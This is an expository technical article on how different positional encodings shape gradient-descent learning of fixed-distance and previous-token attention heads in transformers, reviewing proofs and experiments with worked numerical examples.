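# How positional encoding shapes the learning of attention to a fixed distance back

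## Attention to a fixed distance back, and four ways of supplying position

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that take text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and revise those vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, components called attention heads carry information from one position in the sequence to another. In some heads, the identity of the tokens determines where the head reads. Other heads read, at every position, the token a fixed distance back, such as one or two steps, whatever that token is.

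Networks learn these heads through gradient descent, which changes their parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error (the loss) on the training text. A single attention head without positional information returns exactly the same output when the tokens before the current one are shuffled. Designers therefore usually supply position separately, through a positional encoding, and the choice of encoding affects whether gradient descent produces a fixed-distance head and how quickly.

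### What an attention head computes

The transformer goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and the core of its attention has changed little since. Let $h_i$ be the vector at position $i$. Three trainable matrices turn it into a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ by a dot product, which gives the attention score

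$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt d},$$

where $d$ is the number of components in a query or key. The division by $\sqrt d$ is there for the sake of training. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the raw dot product has variance $d$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would push the next operation into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

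That next operation is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then outputs the weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r \le i} e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

Both sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, the rule that a position may attend only to itself and earlier positions. A language model has to predict the next token, so its prediction must not depend on that token. In practice the mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, and the softmax then gives those positions zero weight. Position 1 can therefore attend only to itself, and position 8 can attend to positions 1 through 8.

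### Fixed-offset attention and its use

Fixed-offset attention puts most of the weight in each row $i$ on position $j = i - K$, whatever the tokens are. $K$ is the offset, and a head with $K = 1$ is a previous-token head. *WavePrune* (2026), a paper on rotary encoding, defines this formally with two tolerances, requiring the weight on the position $K$ back to be at least $1-\varepsilon$ in at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of the rows. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, for example, that weight must be at least 0.9 in at least 95% of the rows. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, use a looser test, which counts a row as correct when the target's score is strictly the highest.

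Such heads are common in working models. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, found them in open models such as Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. In another, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, some heads had offsets of 0, 1 and 2 and others had offsets above 500. The pattern persisted with randomly generated prompts, which is good evidence that it does not depend on what the text says.

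The previous-token head has the best-understood job. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. A model that copies from context should predict "Lovelace" next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in successive layers do this. The first, a previous-token head, copies the identity of "Ada" into the vector at "Lovelace". The second, the induction head, operates at the later "Ada". It attends to "Lovelace" because that position is now marked as preceded by "Ada", and it raises the probability of that token. Without the first step, the induction head would have nothing to match. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that "Lovelace" and the second "Ada" start with no information in common.

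Several experiments support this. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but none in models with one. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), which used a synthetic version of the copying task, single-layer models also failed, and in two-layer models the previous-token and induction heads appeared together, just as the loss dropped. That timing is only correlational, but *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports an intervention on masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks and can attend to tokens on both sides. In a representative run, removing the previous-token head or its mirror image, the next-token head, hurt induction far more than removing any other first-layer head. In three ordinary language models that each use about a billion parameters per token, Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that previous-token and induction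 circuits formed within the first 0.3 to 2.1% of training.

### Where position enters the score

The oldest method adds a position vector $p_i$ to the token's own vector $x_i$, so that a first-layer head receives $h_i = x_i + p_i$. Under learned absolute encoding, each position up to some maximum has its own vector, which starts at random and changes with training like any other parameter. Under sinusoidal encoding the vectors are fixed. In the formula of Vaswani and colleagues, each pair of components holds

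$$\sin\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2m/D}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\left(\frac{i}{10000^{2m/D}}\right),$$

where $D$ is the length of the vector and $m$ numbers the pairs from 0. The wavelengths run from $2\pi$ positions to $10000 \cdot 2\pi$.

For both encodings the score is a product of two sums, and multiplying it out gives four terms, as Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, set out:

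$$\sqrt d\, s_{ij} = \underbrace{x_i^\top W x_j}_{\text{content–content}} + \underbrace{x_i^\top W p_j}_{\text{content–position}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top W x_j}_{\text{position–content}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top W p_j}_{\text{position–position}}, \qquad W = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

The first term compares the two tokens regardless of their positions. The second scores positions according to the current token, and the third scores tokens according to the current position. Only the fourth depends on position alone, so a fixed-offset head needs that term to peak at $j = i-K$ in every row and the other three not to interfere. Sharing the matrix $W$ across all four terms makes this harder, because a change that sharpens the positional pattern also changes how tokens match tokens.

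The two mixed terms may not be much of an obstacle. When Ke and colleagues plotted all four terms for a trained BERT model on a sample of sentences, the mixed terms looked nearly uniform across positions. BERT reads in both directions, so this is only indirect evidence about models with a causal mask. Theorists often drop the mixed terms. For instance, Han and colleagues write the score as a content part plus a position part, each with its own matrix, and study only the position part.

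Rotary encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021), adds nothing to the token vectors. It splits each query and key into pairs of components and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the position: pair $m$ turns by $i\,\theta_m$ at position $i$, usually with $\theta_m = 10000^{-2(m-1)/d}$. The first pair thus turns by one radian per token and the last by little more than a ten-thousandth of one. Write $R_i$ for all these rotations together. Undoing a rotation by $i$ steps and then rotating by $j$ steps amounts to a rotation by $j-i$ steps, so $R_i^\top R_j = R_{j-i}$, and therefore

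$$\sqrt d\, s_{ij} = (R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_i^\top R_j k_j = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j .$$

The score depends on the two positions only through their distance, for any $W_Q$ and $W_K$, both before and after training. It still depends on the tokens, through $q_i$ and $k_j$. Rotary encoding has no separate position–position term. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that additive encodings sum content and position, whereas rotary encoding multiplies them. A rotary head can therefore ignore content only if its queries are nearly the same for every token, and its keys are too.

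Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) describe another difference between sinusoidal and rotary encoding in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. Sinusoidal encoding only shifts the input, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ still affect the score only through their product $W$. Rotary encoding inserts $R_{j-i}$ between the two matrices, so a single product no longer describes the head, and its matching rule changes with distance.

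The most direct scheme is a relative bias, which adds to the content score a number $b_{i-j}$ that depends only on how far back the key lies. The language model T5 learns these numbers and uses the same number for all distances beyond a limit. ALiBi fixes them in advance as a penalty that grows linearly with distance, which can favour near tokens but cannot single out, say, the third one back.

With no positional encoding (NoPE), the score is the content product alone. A first-layer head therefore cannot distinguish a token one step back from the same token five steps back. The causal mask is the only source of information about order, and later layers can use it.

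| Encoding | Score in the first layer | Trainable parameters through which position acts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | $\frac{1}{\sqrt d}(x_i+p_i)^\top W_Q^\top W_K (x_j+p_j)$ | $W_Q$, $W_K$ and one vector $p_i$ per position |
| Sinusoidal | the same, with fixed $p_i$ | $W_Q$, $W_K$ |
| Rotary | $\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K x_j$ | $W_Q$, $W_K$ |
| None | $\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$ | none in this layer |
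| Relative bias | $\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j + b_{i-j}$ | one number $b$ per distance (if learned) |

### The gradient on the scores

Gradient descent reaches all these parameters through the scores, so the place to start is the effect of a single score on the loss $L$. Let $u_i = \partial L/\partial z_i$ be the error signal that arrives at the head's output in row $i$, and let $g_{ij} = -u_i^\top v_j$. This is the benefit of position $j$ to row $i$, meaning the rate at which the loss falls as position $j$ gains weight. Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others in the row, because the softmax has the derivative $\partial \alpha_{ir}/\partial s_{ij} = \alpha_{ir}(\delta_{rj} - \alpha_{ij})$, where $\delta_{rj}$ is 1 if $r=j$ and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then gives

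$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\left(g_{ij} - \bar g_i\right), \qquad \bar g_i = \sum_{r\le i} \alpha_{ir}\, g_{ir} .$$

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derive this step by step in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, with the opposite sign convention. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same formula and interprets it as reinforcement learning, in which an action becomes more probable when its reward exceeds the current average. Under this formula, each score changes in proportion to its weight times how much more its value helps reduce the loss than the average value does. The changes in a row always sum to zero.

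Networks usually start with small random parameters, so all scores begin near zero and row $i$ begins with a weight of about $1/i$ on each candidate. Take a sequence of eight random tokens in which the last position must output the token before it, so $K=1$. Suppose the value at position 7 has benefit 1 and the other seven have benefit 0, which makes the average benefit 1/8. The upward push on the score of position 7 is then $\frac18(1-\frac18) = \frac{7}{64}$, and the downward push on each of the other scores is $\frac18 \cdot \frac18 = \frac{1}{64}$. If the scores were free parameters, one step of size 1 would raise the weight on position 7 from 0.125 to about 0.139.

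The push is small because the weight is small. In this example the push equals $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the target's current weight, so it grows until the weight reaches one half and then shrinks. Learning should therefore start slowly, accelerate, and level off. In a row with 1,000 candidates, the initial push is only about 0.001, roughly a hundredth of what it is with eight. Agarwal and colleagues describe a second source of acceleration. The more weight a position receives from a query, the more its value shifts to suit that query, which raises the position's benefit.

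All this assumes that the right value already stands out. If every value affects the loss equally, each bracket in the formula is zero and no score changes. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) showed this problem in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, using an older translation model, a recurrent network with attention. They trained it to copy its input, where each input was a reordering of the same 40 words. Under uniform attention, every example then looks like the same unordered set of words in both input and output, so the model cannot learn which input word corresponds to which output word. Across 20 random starts, it sometimes failed to learn the task at all. When they drew the 40 words from a pool of 60, so that the sets of words differed between examples, it succeeded every time.

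### Where the gradient goes next

The gradient on the attention scores is the same under every encoding, given the same attention weights, values and error signals. The encoding determines which parameters receive that gradient and whether different positions share those parameters.

Now suppose every position from 2 to 8 must output the token before it. Row $i$ pushes its target's score up by $(i-1)/i^2$ and each competitor's down by $1/i^2$. A learned relative bias has one parameter for distance 1, which receives all seven upward pushes, totaling 1.19. The pushes total −0.53 for distance 0 and −0.28 for distance 2, shrinking to −0.016 for distance 7. The same step of size 1 now raises the target's weight in the last row from 0.125 to about 0.35, compared with 0.139 when the step used that row alone.

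Under learned absolute encoding, part of each push changes the vectors of the two positions involved, such as $p_8$ and $p_7$, which are initially unrelated to $p_3$ and $p_2$. The rest changes $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which all positions share. Under sinusoidal encoding, the position vectors are fixed, so each push changes only the two matrices. Rotary encoding also leaves only the matrices to adjust, but one step back is the same rotation in every row, so the seven pushes add up to the extent that the keys and queries of different tokens share a direction. Without any encoding, the pushes on a first-layer head change how well particular tokens match. Random tokens are no more likely to match when they are neighbours, so these changes cannot add up to a preference for the previous position.

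Training may fail to find a parameter setting that produces attention to a fixed distance back, even when one exists. Whether one exists is a matter of algebra. Han and colleagues note that if a single head sees position only through its encoding, removing the encoding makes the positional score constant, so no solution exists. Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoids because they hypothesized that these would make relative attention easy to learn, since the vector for position $i+K$ is a fixed linear function of the vector for position $i$. This relation shows that a suitable matrix exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. Their own test could not settle the question either, because learned and sinusoidal vectors gave nearly identical translation scores.

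In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) accept that transformers without positional encoding can represent what those with rotary encoding can, but argue that the two differ in how fast they develop positional patterns.

The last outcome is length generalization, which is whether the head still works on sequences longer than any in training. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, point out that a learned vector for a position beyond the training length never enters the loss, so its gradient is exactly zero and it encodes nothing about the offset. The rotary formula, by contrast, gives distance 1 the same meaning at position 8 and at position 800. Even with a correct rule, however, the target's share of the attention weight can shrink as the text grows.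 If the target's score is 3 higher than every other score, it gets 74% of the weight among 8 candidates but only about 2.5% among 800.

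## Learned absolute positions: the proof that gradient descent finds the parent token

When every position has its own vector, some setting of the attention matrices produces a previous-token head. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved that gradient descent finds such a setting in a simplified two-layer transformer. Their proof allows each position to have its own target anywhere earlier in the sequence, and a previous-token head is the case where every target is one step back.

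### The task

Nichani and colleagues use a diagram that gives each position $i$ at most one earlier position $p(i)$, its parent. All sequences share the diagram, but each gets a fresh transition matrix $\pi$, in which $\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that a token is $s'$ when its parent is $s$. Positions without a parent, called roots, take their tokens from $\mu$, the long-run token frequencies under $\pi$. The last token is equally likely to be any of the $S$ possible tokens, and the model must predict what would follow it under $\pi$.

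Memorizing the transitions doesn't help, because they change from one sequence to the next. The model has to estimate them from the current sequence. If the last token is "a", it should find the positions whose parent is "a" and count which tokens appear there. To do this, it needs to know the diagram, which is the same for every sequence but isn't included in the input.

If $p(i) = i-1$ throughout, the sequence up to the last token is a Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before. The counting procedure is then an induction head, which needs a previous-token head in the first layer. If instead each even position has the position before it as parent and the odd positions have none, the sequence is a list of input–output pairs.

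### A transformer reduced to two matrices

Position $i$ has a one-hot vector, with a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and tokens have one-hot vectors too. The model concatenates the token and position vectors instead of adding them, and each layer appends its output to its input instead of summing the two. Nichani and colleagues prove that this "disentangled" transformer can compute the same functions as an ordinary transformer made only of attention layers.

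When they trained the full disentangled model, nearly all its weights stayed small apart from three blocks. For the proof they therefore train only two matrices and fix everything else. The first, $A^{(1)}$, acts on positions. Because the position vectors are one-hot, the attention score of position $i$ on position $j$ is the entry $A^{(1)}_{ij}$. The first layer is a table with one free number for each allowed pair of positions, or 210 numbers for a sequence of 20 tokens.

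The other matrix, $A^{(2)}$, compares tokens in the second layer. It starts as $\beta_0$ times the identity matrix, so the last position gives position $i$ a score of $\beta_0$ times the weight that row $i$ of the first layer puts on copies of the last token. If each position attends to its parent in the first layer, the highest scores go to exactly the positions whose parent token matches the last token. The model's prediction is the average of the tokens at all positions, weighted by this second-layer attention.

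The table starts at zero, so attention is initially uniform, and $\beta_0$ is very small. Gradient descent changes only the table in the first stage of training and only $A^{(2)}$ in the second. Both stages use the exact average loss over all possible sequences, so there is no sampling noise.

### What the gradient on the table measures

At the start the last position attends almost uniformly to the whole sequence, and the predicted probabilities are close to the plain token frequencies. Now let row $i$ put slightly more weight on position $j$. In sequences whose last token equals $s_j$, the second layer then puts slightly more weight on position $i$, and the predicted probability of the token $s_i$ rises. This helps if $s_i$ is more likely after $s_j$ than it is in general. Averaged over sequences, the benefit is proportional to

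$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\pi(s_i \mid s_j)}{\mu(s_i)}\right] - 1 .$$

If the tokens at $i$ and $j$ are independent, the ratio averages exactly 1 and $g_{ij}$ is zero. The gradient on the table is then, up to an error that shrinks with sequence length,

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial A^{(1)}_{ij}} \approx \frac{\beta_0}{ST}\,\alpha_{ij}\left(g_{ij} - \sum_{r \le i}\alpha_{ir}\,g_{ir}\right),$$

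where $T$ is the length of the sequence and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the current first-layer weight. This is the general formula for the gradient on an attention score, with a benefit of $\beta_0\, g_{ij}/(ST)$. The factor $1/S$ appears because the last token matches any given token only one time in $S$, and $1/T$ because the last position initially gives each position only that share of its attention. The factor $\beta_0$ explains why the second layer cannot start at exactly zero in this scheme: the first layer would receive no gradient.

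For the parent, the average has a familiar form. The pair ($s_{p(i)}$, $s_i$) takes the values $(s, s')$ with probability $\mu(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s)$, and substituting this gives

$$g_{i,p(i)} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\mu(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s)^2}{\mu(s')} - 1\right].$$

This is the $\chi^2$ mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of statistical dependence. In general it is the sum of $P(y,z)^2 / \big(P(y)P(z)\big)$ over all pairs of values $(y,z)$, minus 1, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

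For any other position $j$, the entry $g_{ij}$ is not itself a mutual information. It combines the joint distribution of $i$ and its parent with the joint distribution of $i$ and $j$. Since $ab \le \frac12(a^2+b^2)$, however, it cannot exceed the average of the two corresponding mutual informations:

$$g_{ij} \le \tfrac12\, I(s_i; s_{p(i)}) + \tfrac12\, I(s_i; s_j).$$

The data processing inequality completes the argument. If one variable affects another only through an intermediary, it cannot carry more information about the outcome than the intermediary does. In a chain, the token two steps back affects the current token only through the previous one, so $I(s_i; s_j)$ is smaller than $I(s_i; s_{p(i)})$, and the average of the two is also smaller than $I(s_i; s_{p(i)})$. The parent therefore has the largest entry among the earlier positions. Nichani and colleagues also show that the margin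 is at least $\gamma^3/2S$, where $\gamma$ is a constant such that every transition has probability above $\gamma/S$ and the next token depends enough on the current one.

The inequality does not help with position $i$ itself, because no other token is more informative about a token than the token itself. For this case, the proof assumes that every transition has probability $1/S$ when the transition matrices are averaged over sequences. On average, a token is then no more likely to repeat than to change to any other given token, so $g_{ii}$ is zero.

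### A chain with two states

Suppose a chain has two equally common tokens, and each step keeps the same token with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. Neighbouring tokens then have a correlation of 0.8, and each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.8. The $\chi^2$ mutual information here equals the squared correlation, which is 0.64 at distance 1, 0.41 at distance 2 and 0.26 at distance 3.

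The gradient entries fall more slowly with distance than the mutual information does. At distance 2 the tokens agree with probability 0.82, so the average ratio is $0.82 \cdot \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.18 \cdot \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 1.51$, and subtracting 1 gives an entry of 0.51. In general, the entry at distance $k$ is $0.8^{k+1}$ and the mutual information is $0.8^{2k}$, so the two are equal only at the parent, where $k = 1$.

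This formula also gives an entry of 0.8 at distance 0, which is larger than the parent's. If every sequence came from this chain, the first layer would learn to attend to the current token. This works because the second layer would then look for copies of the last token and predict that token again, which is right 90% of the time. The assumption about average transitions rules out this shortcut. Suppose half the sequences come from the chain above and the other half from one that switches with probability 0.9. The second chain has correlation −0.8, so its entries at even distances have the opposite sign and cancel those of the first.

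| Distance back | Squared correlation | Gradient entry if all sequences tend to stay | Gradient entry if half stay and half switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the token itself) | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 (the parent) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

With the mixed sequences, the parent token has a clear advantage. The example also shows that a previous-token head depends on both the variety of the training data and the dependence between neighbouring tokens. The proof does not cover natural text, which does not satisfy the assumption exactly because some words follow others in nearly every document.

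### How fast each row learns

Attention starts out uniform, so the initial gradient is smaller in later rows, which have more candidates. For the mixed two-state sequences, the upward push on the parent's score is 0.057 in row 8 and 0.0077 in row 80, leaving out the common factor $\beta_0/(ST)$. Row 80 therefore starts learning about seven times more slowly, even though the dependence between neighbours is the same in both rows.

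Once the parent's score is ahead, it stays ahead, because its higher weight makes its push larger and $g_{ij}$ still favours it. Nichani and colleagues show that its lead grows at each step by at least a constant times $\beta_0\,\alpha(1-\alpha)/T$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the parent. This bound has the same slow start and levelling off as the earlier eight-token example. When the first stage finishes, each row with a parent gives it a weight of at least 1 minus a term of order $1/T$. Rows without a parent stay close to uniform. The last row is one of these because the task makes the last token random.

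For a given step size, this bound on the number of training steps grows as $T^2 \log T / \beta_0$, and the proof also requires $\beta_0$ to be at most about $T^{-3/2}$ for a Markov chain. Together, these make the bound grow by a factor of more than eleven whenever the sequence length doubles. The bound is an upper limit, so actual training may be much faster.

In the second stage, $A^{(2)}$ grows until the last position attends almost entirely to the positions that matter, and the loss approaches its minimum as sequences get longer. The guarantee on the loss is much weaker than the one on the attention weights. For a Markov chain, the proof bounds the excess loss by a constant times $(\log^2 T / T)^{\gamma/24}$, with $\gamma$ below 1. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound requires a sequence at least $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) times longer. The trained model also predicts well for transition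 matrices it has not seen, provided that none of their transitions is too rare.

### Nothing links one row to the next

This model has to learn to read one step back separately for each row. Row 8 must learn to read position 7, row 9 must learn to read position 8, and so on. Each row has its own scores, and in the first stage the gradient for a row depends almost entirely on the tokens at that position and before it. If row 9 received no useful signal, its attention would stay uniform even if rows 8 and 10 had learned perfectly.

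The advantage of the table is that it can represent any assignment of parents. For example, position 12 might read position 3 while position 13 reads position 9. The proof never uses the fact that neighbouring rows have similar targets, and gradient descent finds the regular pattern of a previous-token head no more easily than this irregular one.

The proof requires the sequence to have a large "effective length", defined as $T$ divided by the largest number of childless positions in any connected part of the diagram. A Markov chain has one childless position, so its effective length is $T$. If position 1 were the parent of every other position, the effective length would be about 1 and the theorem would give no useful guarantee. Such a sequence contains transitions from only one token, so the model could not estimate the rest of $\pi$ anyway.

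The drawback of this flexibility is that training one row doesn't improve the others, as it would if all positions shared a parameter for distance 1, and rows beyond the training length are never trained. The table also grows with the square of the sequence length, so a sequence of 1,000 tokens already has about half a million scores.

Real learned absolute encodings fall between these extremes, since all their rows share the query and key matrices. Nichani and colleagues prove that the two kinds of transformer can compute the same functions. Gradient descent may still follow different paths in the two, because changing a vector or a shared matrix changes many scores at once, while changing one entry of the table changes only one score.

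### Experiments beyond the proof

In their experiments, Nichani and colleagues dropped several of these simplifications. They trained all the matrices of the full disentangled model together, starting from zero, on sequences of 20 tokens with 10 possible values. The position block of the first layer still came to match the diagram, whether the diagram was a Markov chain, a list of pairs or a random assignment of parents. The two training stages and the hand-picked zeros therefore don't seem essential.

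They then measured the attention weight on the parent in 20 random diagrams, each with 20 positions and three possible tokens. Each position was a root with probability one half and otherwise had a random earlier position as its parent. The weight averaged 0.837, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across diagrams. Uniform attention would give 0.1 in row 10. The weight was high at all positions, so at this length the slower start of later rows did not stop them from learning.

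Results were similar in a more ordinary transformer, which had MLPs (layers that process each position separately) after its attention layers. It added random 30-dimensional position vectors to random token vectors, so all four content and position terms could affect the score. The average first-layer attention still roughly matched the diagram, although with a random diagram the roots attended to the first token instead of spreading their attention evenly.

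Nichani and colleagues also tried diagrams with two or three parents per position, using one first-layer head for each parent. Heads that start identical receive identical gradients and stay identical, so they started these runs from small random weights. Each head then learned to attend to a different parent. When each token depended on the three before it, the heads attended 1, 2 and 3 positions back. They had no proof for this case, because a proof would have to show how each head comes to attend to a different parent.

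### Position vectors that overlap

One-hot vectors need as many components as there are positions. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) instead studies random position vectors, which can have fewer. Each component has variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of components. Every vector then has length close to 1, and the dot product of two different vectors is typically of size $1/\sqrt d$.

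In their account, a weight matrix works as an associative memory, a store of pairs from which one member retrieves the other. To store the pair (position $t$, position $t-1$), one adds the outer product $p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$, the matrix whose entries are all the products of a component of $p_t$ with a component of $p_{t-1}$. A previous-token head is the sum of these over all positions:

$$W = \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad p_i^\top W p_j = \sum_{t=2}^{T} (p_i^\top p_t)(p_{t-1}^\top p_j).$$

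If the vectors were exactly orthogonal, only the term with $t = i$ and $t-1 = j$ would be nonzero. The score would be 1 for the previous position and 0 for every other, so the sum would give the same scores as the one-hot table.

With random vectors, the score of a wrong position $j$ contains noise from several terms. Two are single overlaps, one between $p_{i-1}$ and $p_j$ and the other between $p_i$ and $p_{j+1}$, each of size about $1/\sqrt d$. The others, nearly $T$ of them, are products of two overlaps, and each product has size about $1/d$ and a random sign. The total therefore has a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt{2/d + T/d^2}$. With $d = 128$ and $T = 256$, the values in the main experiments of Bietti and colleagues, this is 0.18, while the correct score is about 1. The highest score among 255 wrong positions would typically be around 0.5.

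The correct position usually still has the highest score, but a score of 1 is far too low to concentrate the softmax on one position out of 256. Training has to scale up $W$, which also scales up the noise. Multiplying $W$ by 10 would put about 99% of the last row's weight on the previous position if the vectors were orthogonal, and roughly 95% with noise of this size. Longer sequences add more terms to the sum and more positions to the softmax, so they need vectors with more dimensions for the same precision.

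### How gradient descent stores the pairs

Bietti and colleagues generate character-level sequences using the statistics of a small Shakespeare dataset with 65 distinct characters. Within each sequence, a few trigger characters are each always followed by the same character, but these successors change from one sequence to the next. After seeing a trigger once, a model can predict its successor by copying the character that followed it earlier. An ordinary two-layer transformer did this with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95% when they varied. A single-layer transformer reached about 55%.

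To follow the learning process, they froze much of the network at its random starting values: the token and position vectors, the output vectors, the value matrices of both layers and the output matrix of the first. They set the query matrices to the identity, so one trainable matrix per layer determines the attention scores. They also trained the second layer's output matrix.

For this model they sketch how three gradient steps, one per matrix, can build an induction head. The second layer's output matrix comes first, then its attention matrix, and the first layer's attention matrix last. After the third step, the score of position $t$ on position $s$ is approximately proportional to

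$$\frac{1}{t}\,P(t_q = t-1)\left(\mathbb{1}[s=t-1] - \frac1t\right), \qquad s \le t,$$

where $t_q$ is the position at which the trigger first occurs and $\mathbb{1}[s=t-1]$ is 1 for the previous position and 0 otherwise. The step raises the score of the previous position and lowers the others slightly. In effect it adds outer products of neighbouring position vectors, each with its own strength.

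These strengths depend on the row in two ways. The factor $1/t$ comes from uniform attention, as in the proof of Nichani and colleagues. The other factor depends on the data, because a row learns to read the previous position only to the extent that a first trigger occurs there. In the experiments, triggers tended to first appear early in the sequence, so the first 64 positions learned their links to the previous position much faster than later ones. Some late links were still weaker after training. So even with shared matrices, an absolute encoding can produce a head that works well at the start of the text and less reliably further on.

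The order of the steps matters too. When Bietti and colleagues froze the second layer's output matrix for the first 300 iterations, the attention matrices learned nothing during that time. The output matrix, however, learned its associations while attention was still nearly uniform. The right value must therefore stand out before attention can move towards it. Nichani and colleagues meet this requirement by construction, since their reduced model has a correct output matrix and a second layer that is already slightly biased in the right direction.

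The three-step result is less complete than the proof for the table. It assumes one trigger per sequence, uniform token statistics and a loss that counts only the prediction after the trigger's second appearance. It replaces the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation and computes the first layer's scores from positions alone. It also assumes a vocabulary much larger than the sequence length, whereas Nichani and colleagues need sequences much longer than the vocabulary. It treats $d$ as large enough for the overlaps to be negligible, so it gives no threshold at which the noise would spoil learning.

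Neither analysis trains the position vectors, as a learned absolute encoding does. This may matter little at the start of training. If the attention matrix starts at zero, changing a position vector does not change the first-layer scores, so the matrix has to change first. Later, training could reshape the vectors, for example by reducing harmful overlaps. Bietti and colleagues did train all the parameters of one model, including the position vectors. That model also had nonlinear MLPs and layer normalization, which rescales each position's vector, and it appeared to learn the same associations. In a model with four heads per layer, mostly one first-layer head attended to the previous token.

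### Later relaxations

*Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has since proved a result for several parents, though for a different training objective. Heads trained to maximize ordinary mutual information can all converge on the same parent, so Cheng, Huang and colleagues tie each head to a different pairwise relationship, such as how the current token depends on its nearest parent, averaged over the others. If these relationships differ from one another, gradient ascent on their objective reaches the optimum in a polynomial number of steps. With one version of the objective, the attention weights match the diagram. The proof keeps the one-hot positions and the purely positional scores. Because the objective separates the heads, the theorem does not explain how heads learn to attend to different parents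 under ordinary next-token prediction, as they did in the experiments with two and three parents.

One-step calculations also appear outside copying tasks. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) considers four-token sequences in which the model predicts the last token from the first three. Starting from uniform attention, one gradient step on the positional scores raises the third position's score above the other two, and a large enough step puts most of the attention there. The model also makes its prediction at the third position, so it is attending to its own position, at offset 0. The calculation again assumes that the value matrix is already learned.

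For first-order Markov chains, *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) adapts the two-stage proof to a transformer that includes an MLP and, in the second stage, layer normalization. The analysis assumes the MLP already produces the right output, so the MLP does not have to learn anything. The conditions on the transition matrices are much the same as before. The larger change is in the first layer, where a single trainable number for each distance replaces the table of position pairs.

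## One learned weight per distance: what sharing across positions changes

With a table of position pairs, a model must learn separately to read position 7 from row 8 and position 8 from row 9. In many later proofs, each first-layer head instead has one trainable number $w_k$ for each distance $k$, so both cases share $w_1$. The attention score is then $s_{ij} = w_{i-j}$, a relative bias without the content term.

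Sharing one weight per distance makes the algebra much easier. If a head sees only the last $M$ tokens, every row after the first $M$ has the same attention weights, $\alpha_k = e^{w_k} / \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{w_m}$. A proof then only has to track how far $w_K$ exceeds the other $M-1$ learned weights, rather than treat each row separately. The drawback is that much of the result is already built into the model. Such a head always reads a fixed mixture of offsets, so training only has to determine which ones.

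### How many rows train each weight

The gradient on $w_k$ is the sum of the gradients on all scores at distance $k$:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = -\sum_{i=k+1}^{T} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{i,\,i-k}} .$$

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh et al., 2026) derives the gradient as a sum along one diagonal of the score matrix. For a previous-token head on $T$ positions, a table has $T-1$ separate entries to learn, each trained by only one row per sequence, while a relative bias has a single number trained by all $T-1$ rows.

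The next table gives the initial push on these parameters in the earlier example, where attention starts uniform and only the previous token has a benefit, equal to 1.

| Positions | Table entries to learn | Rows that train $w_1$ | Push on the table's last-row entry | Push on $w_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 7 | 0.109 | 1.19 |
| 256 | 255 | 255 | 0.0039 | 4.48 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 999 | 0.0010 | 5.84 |

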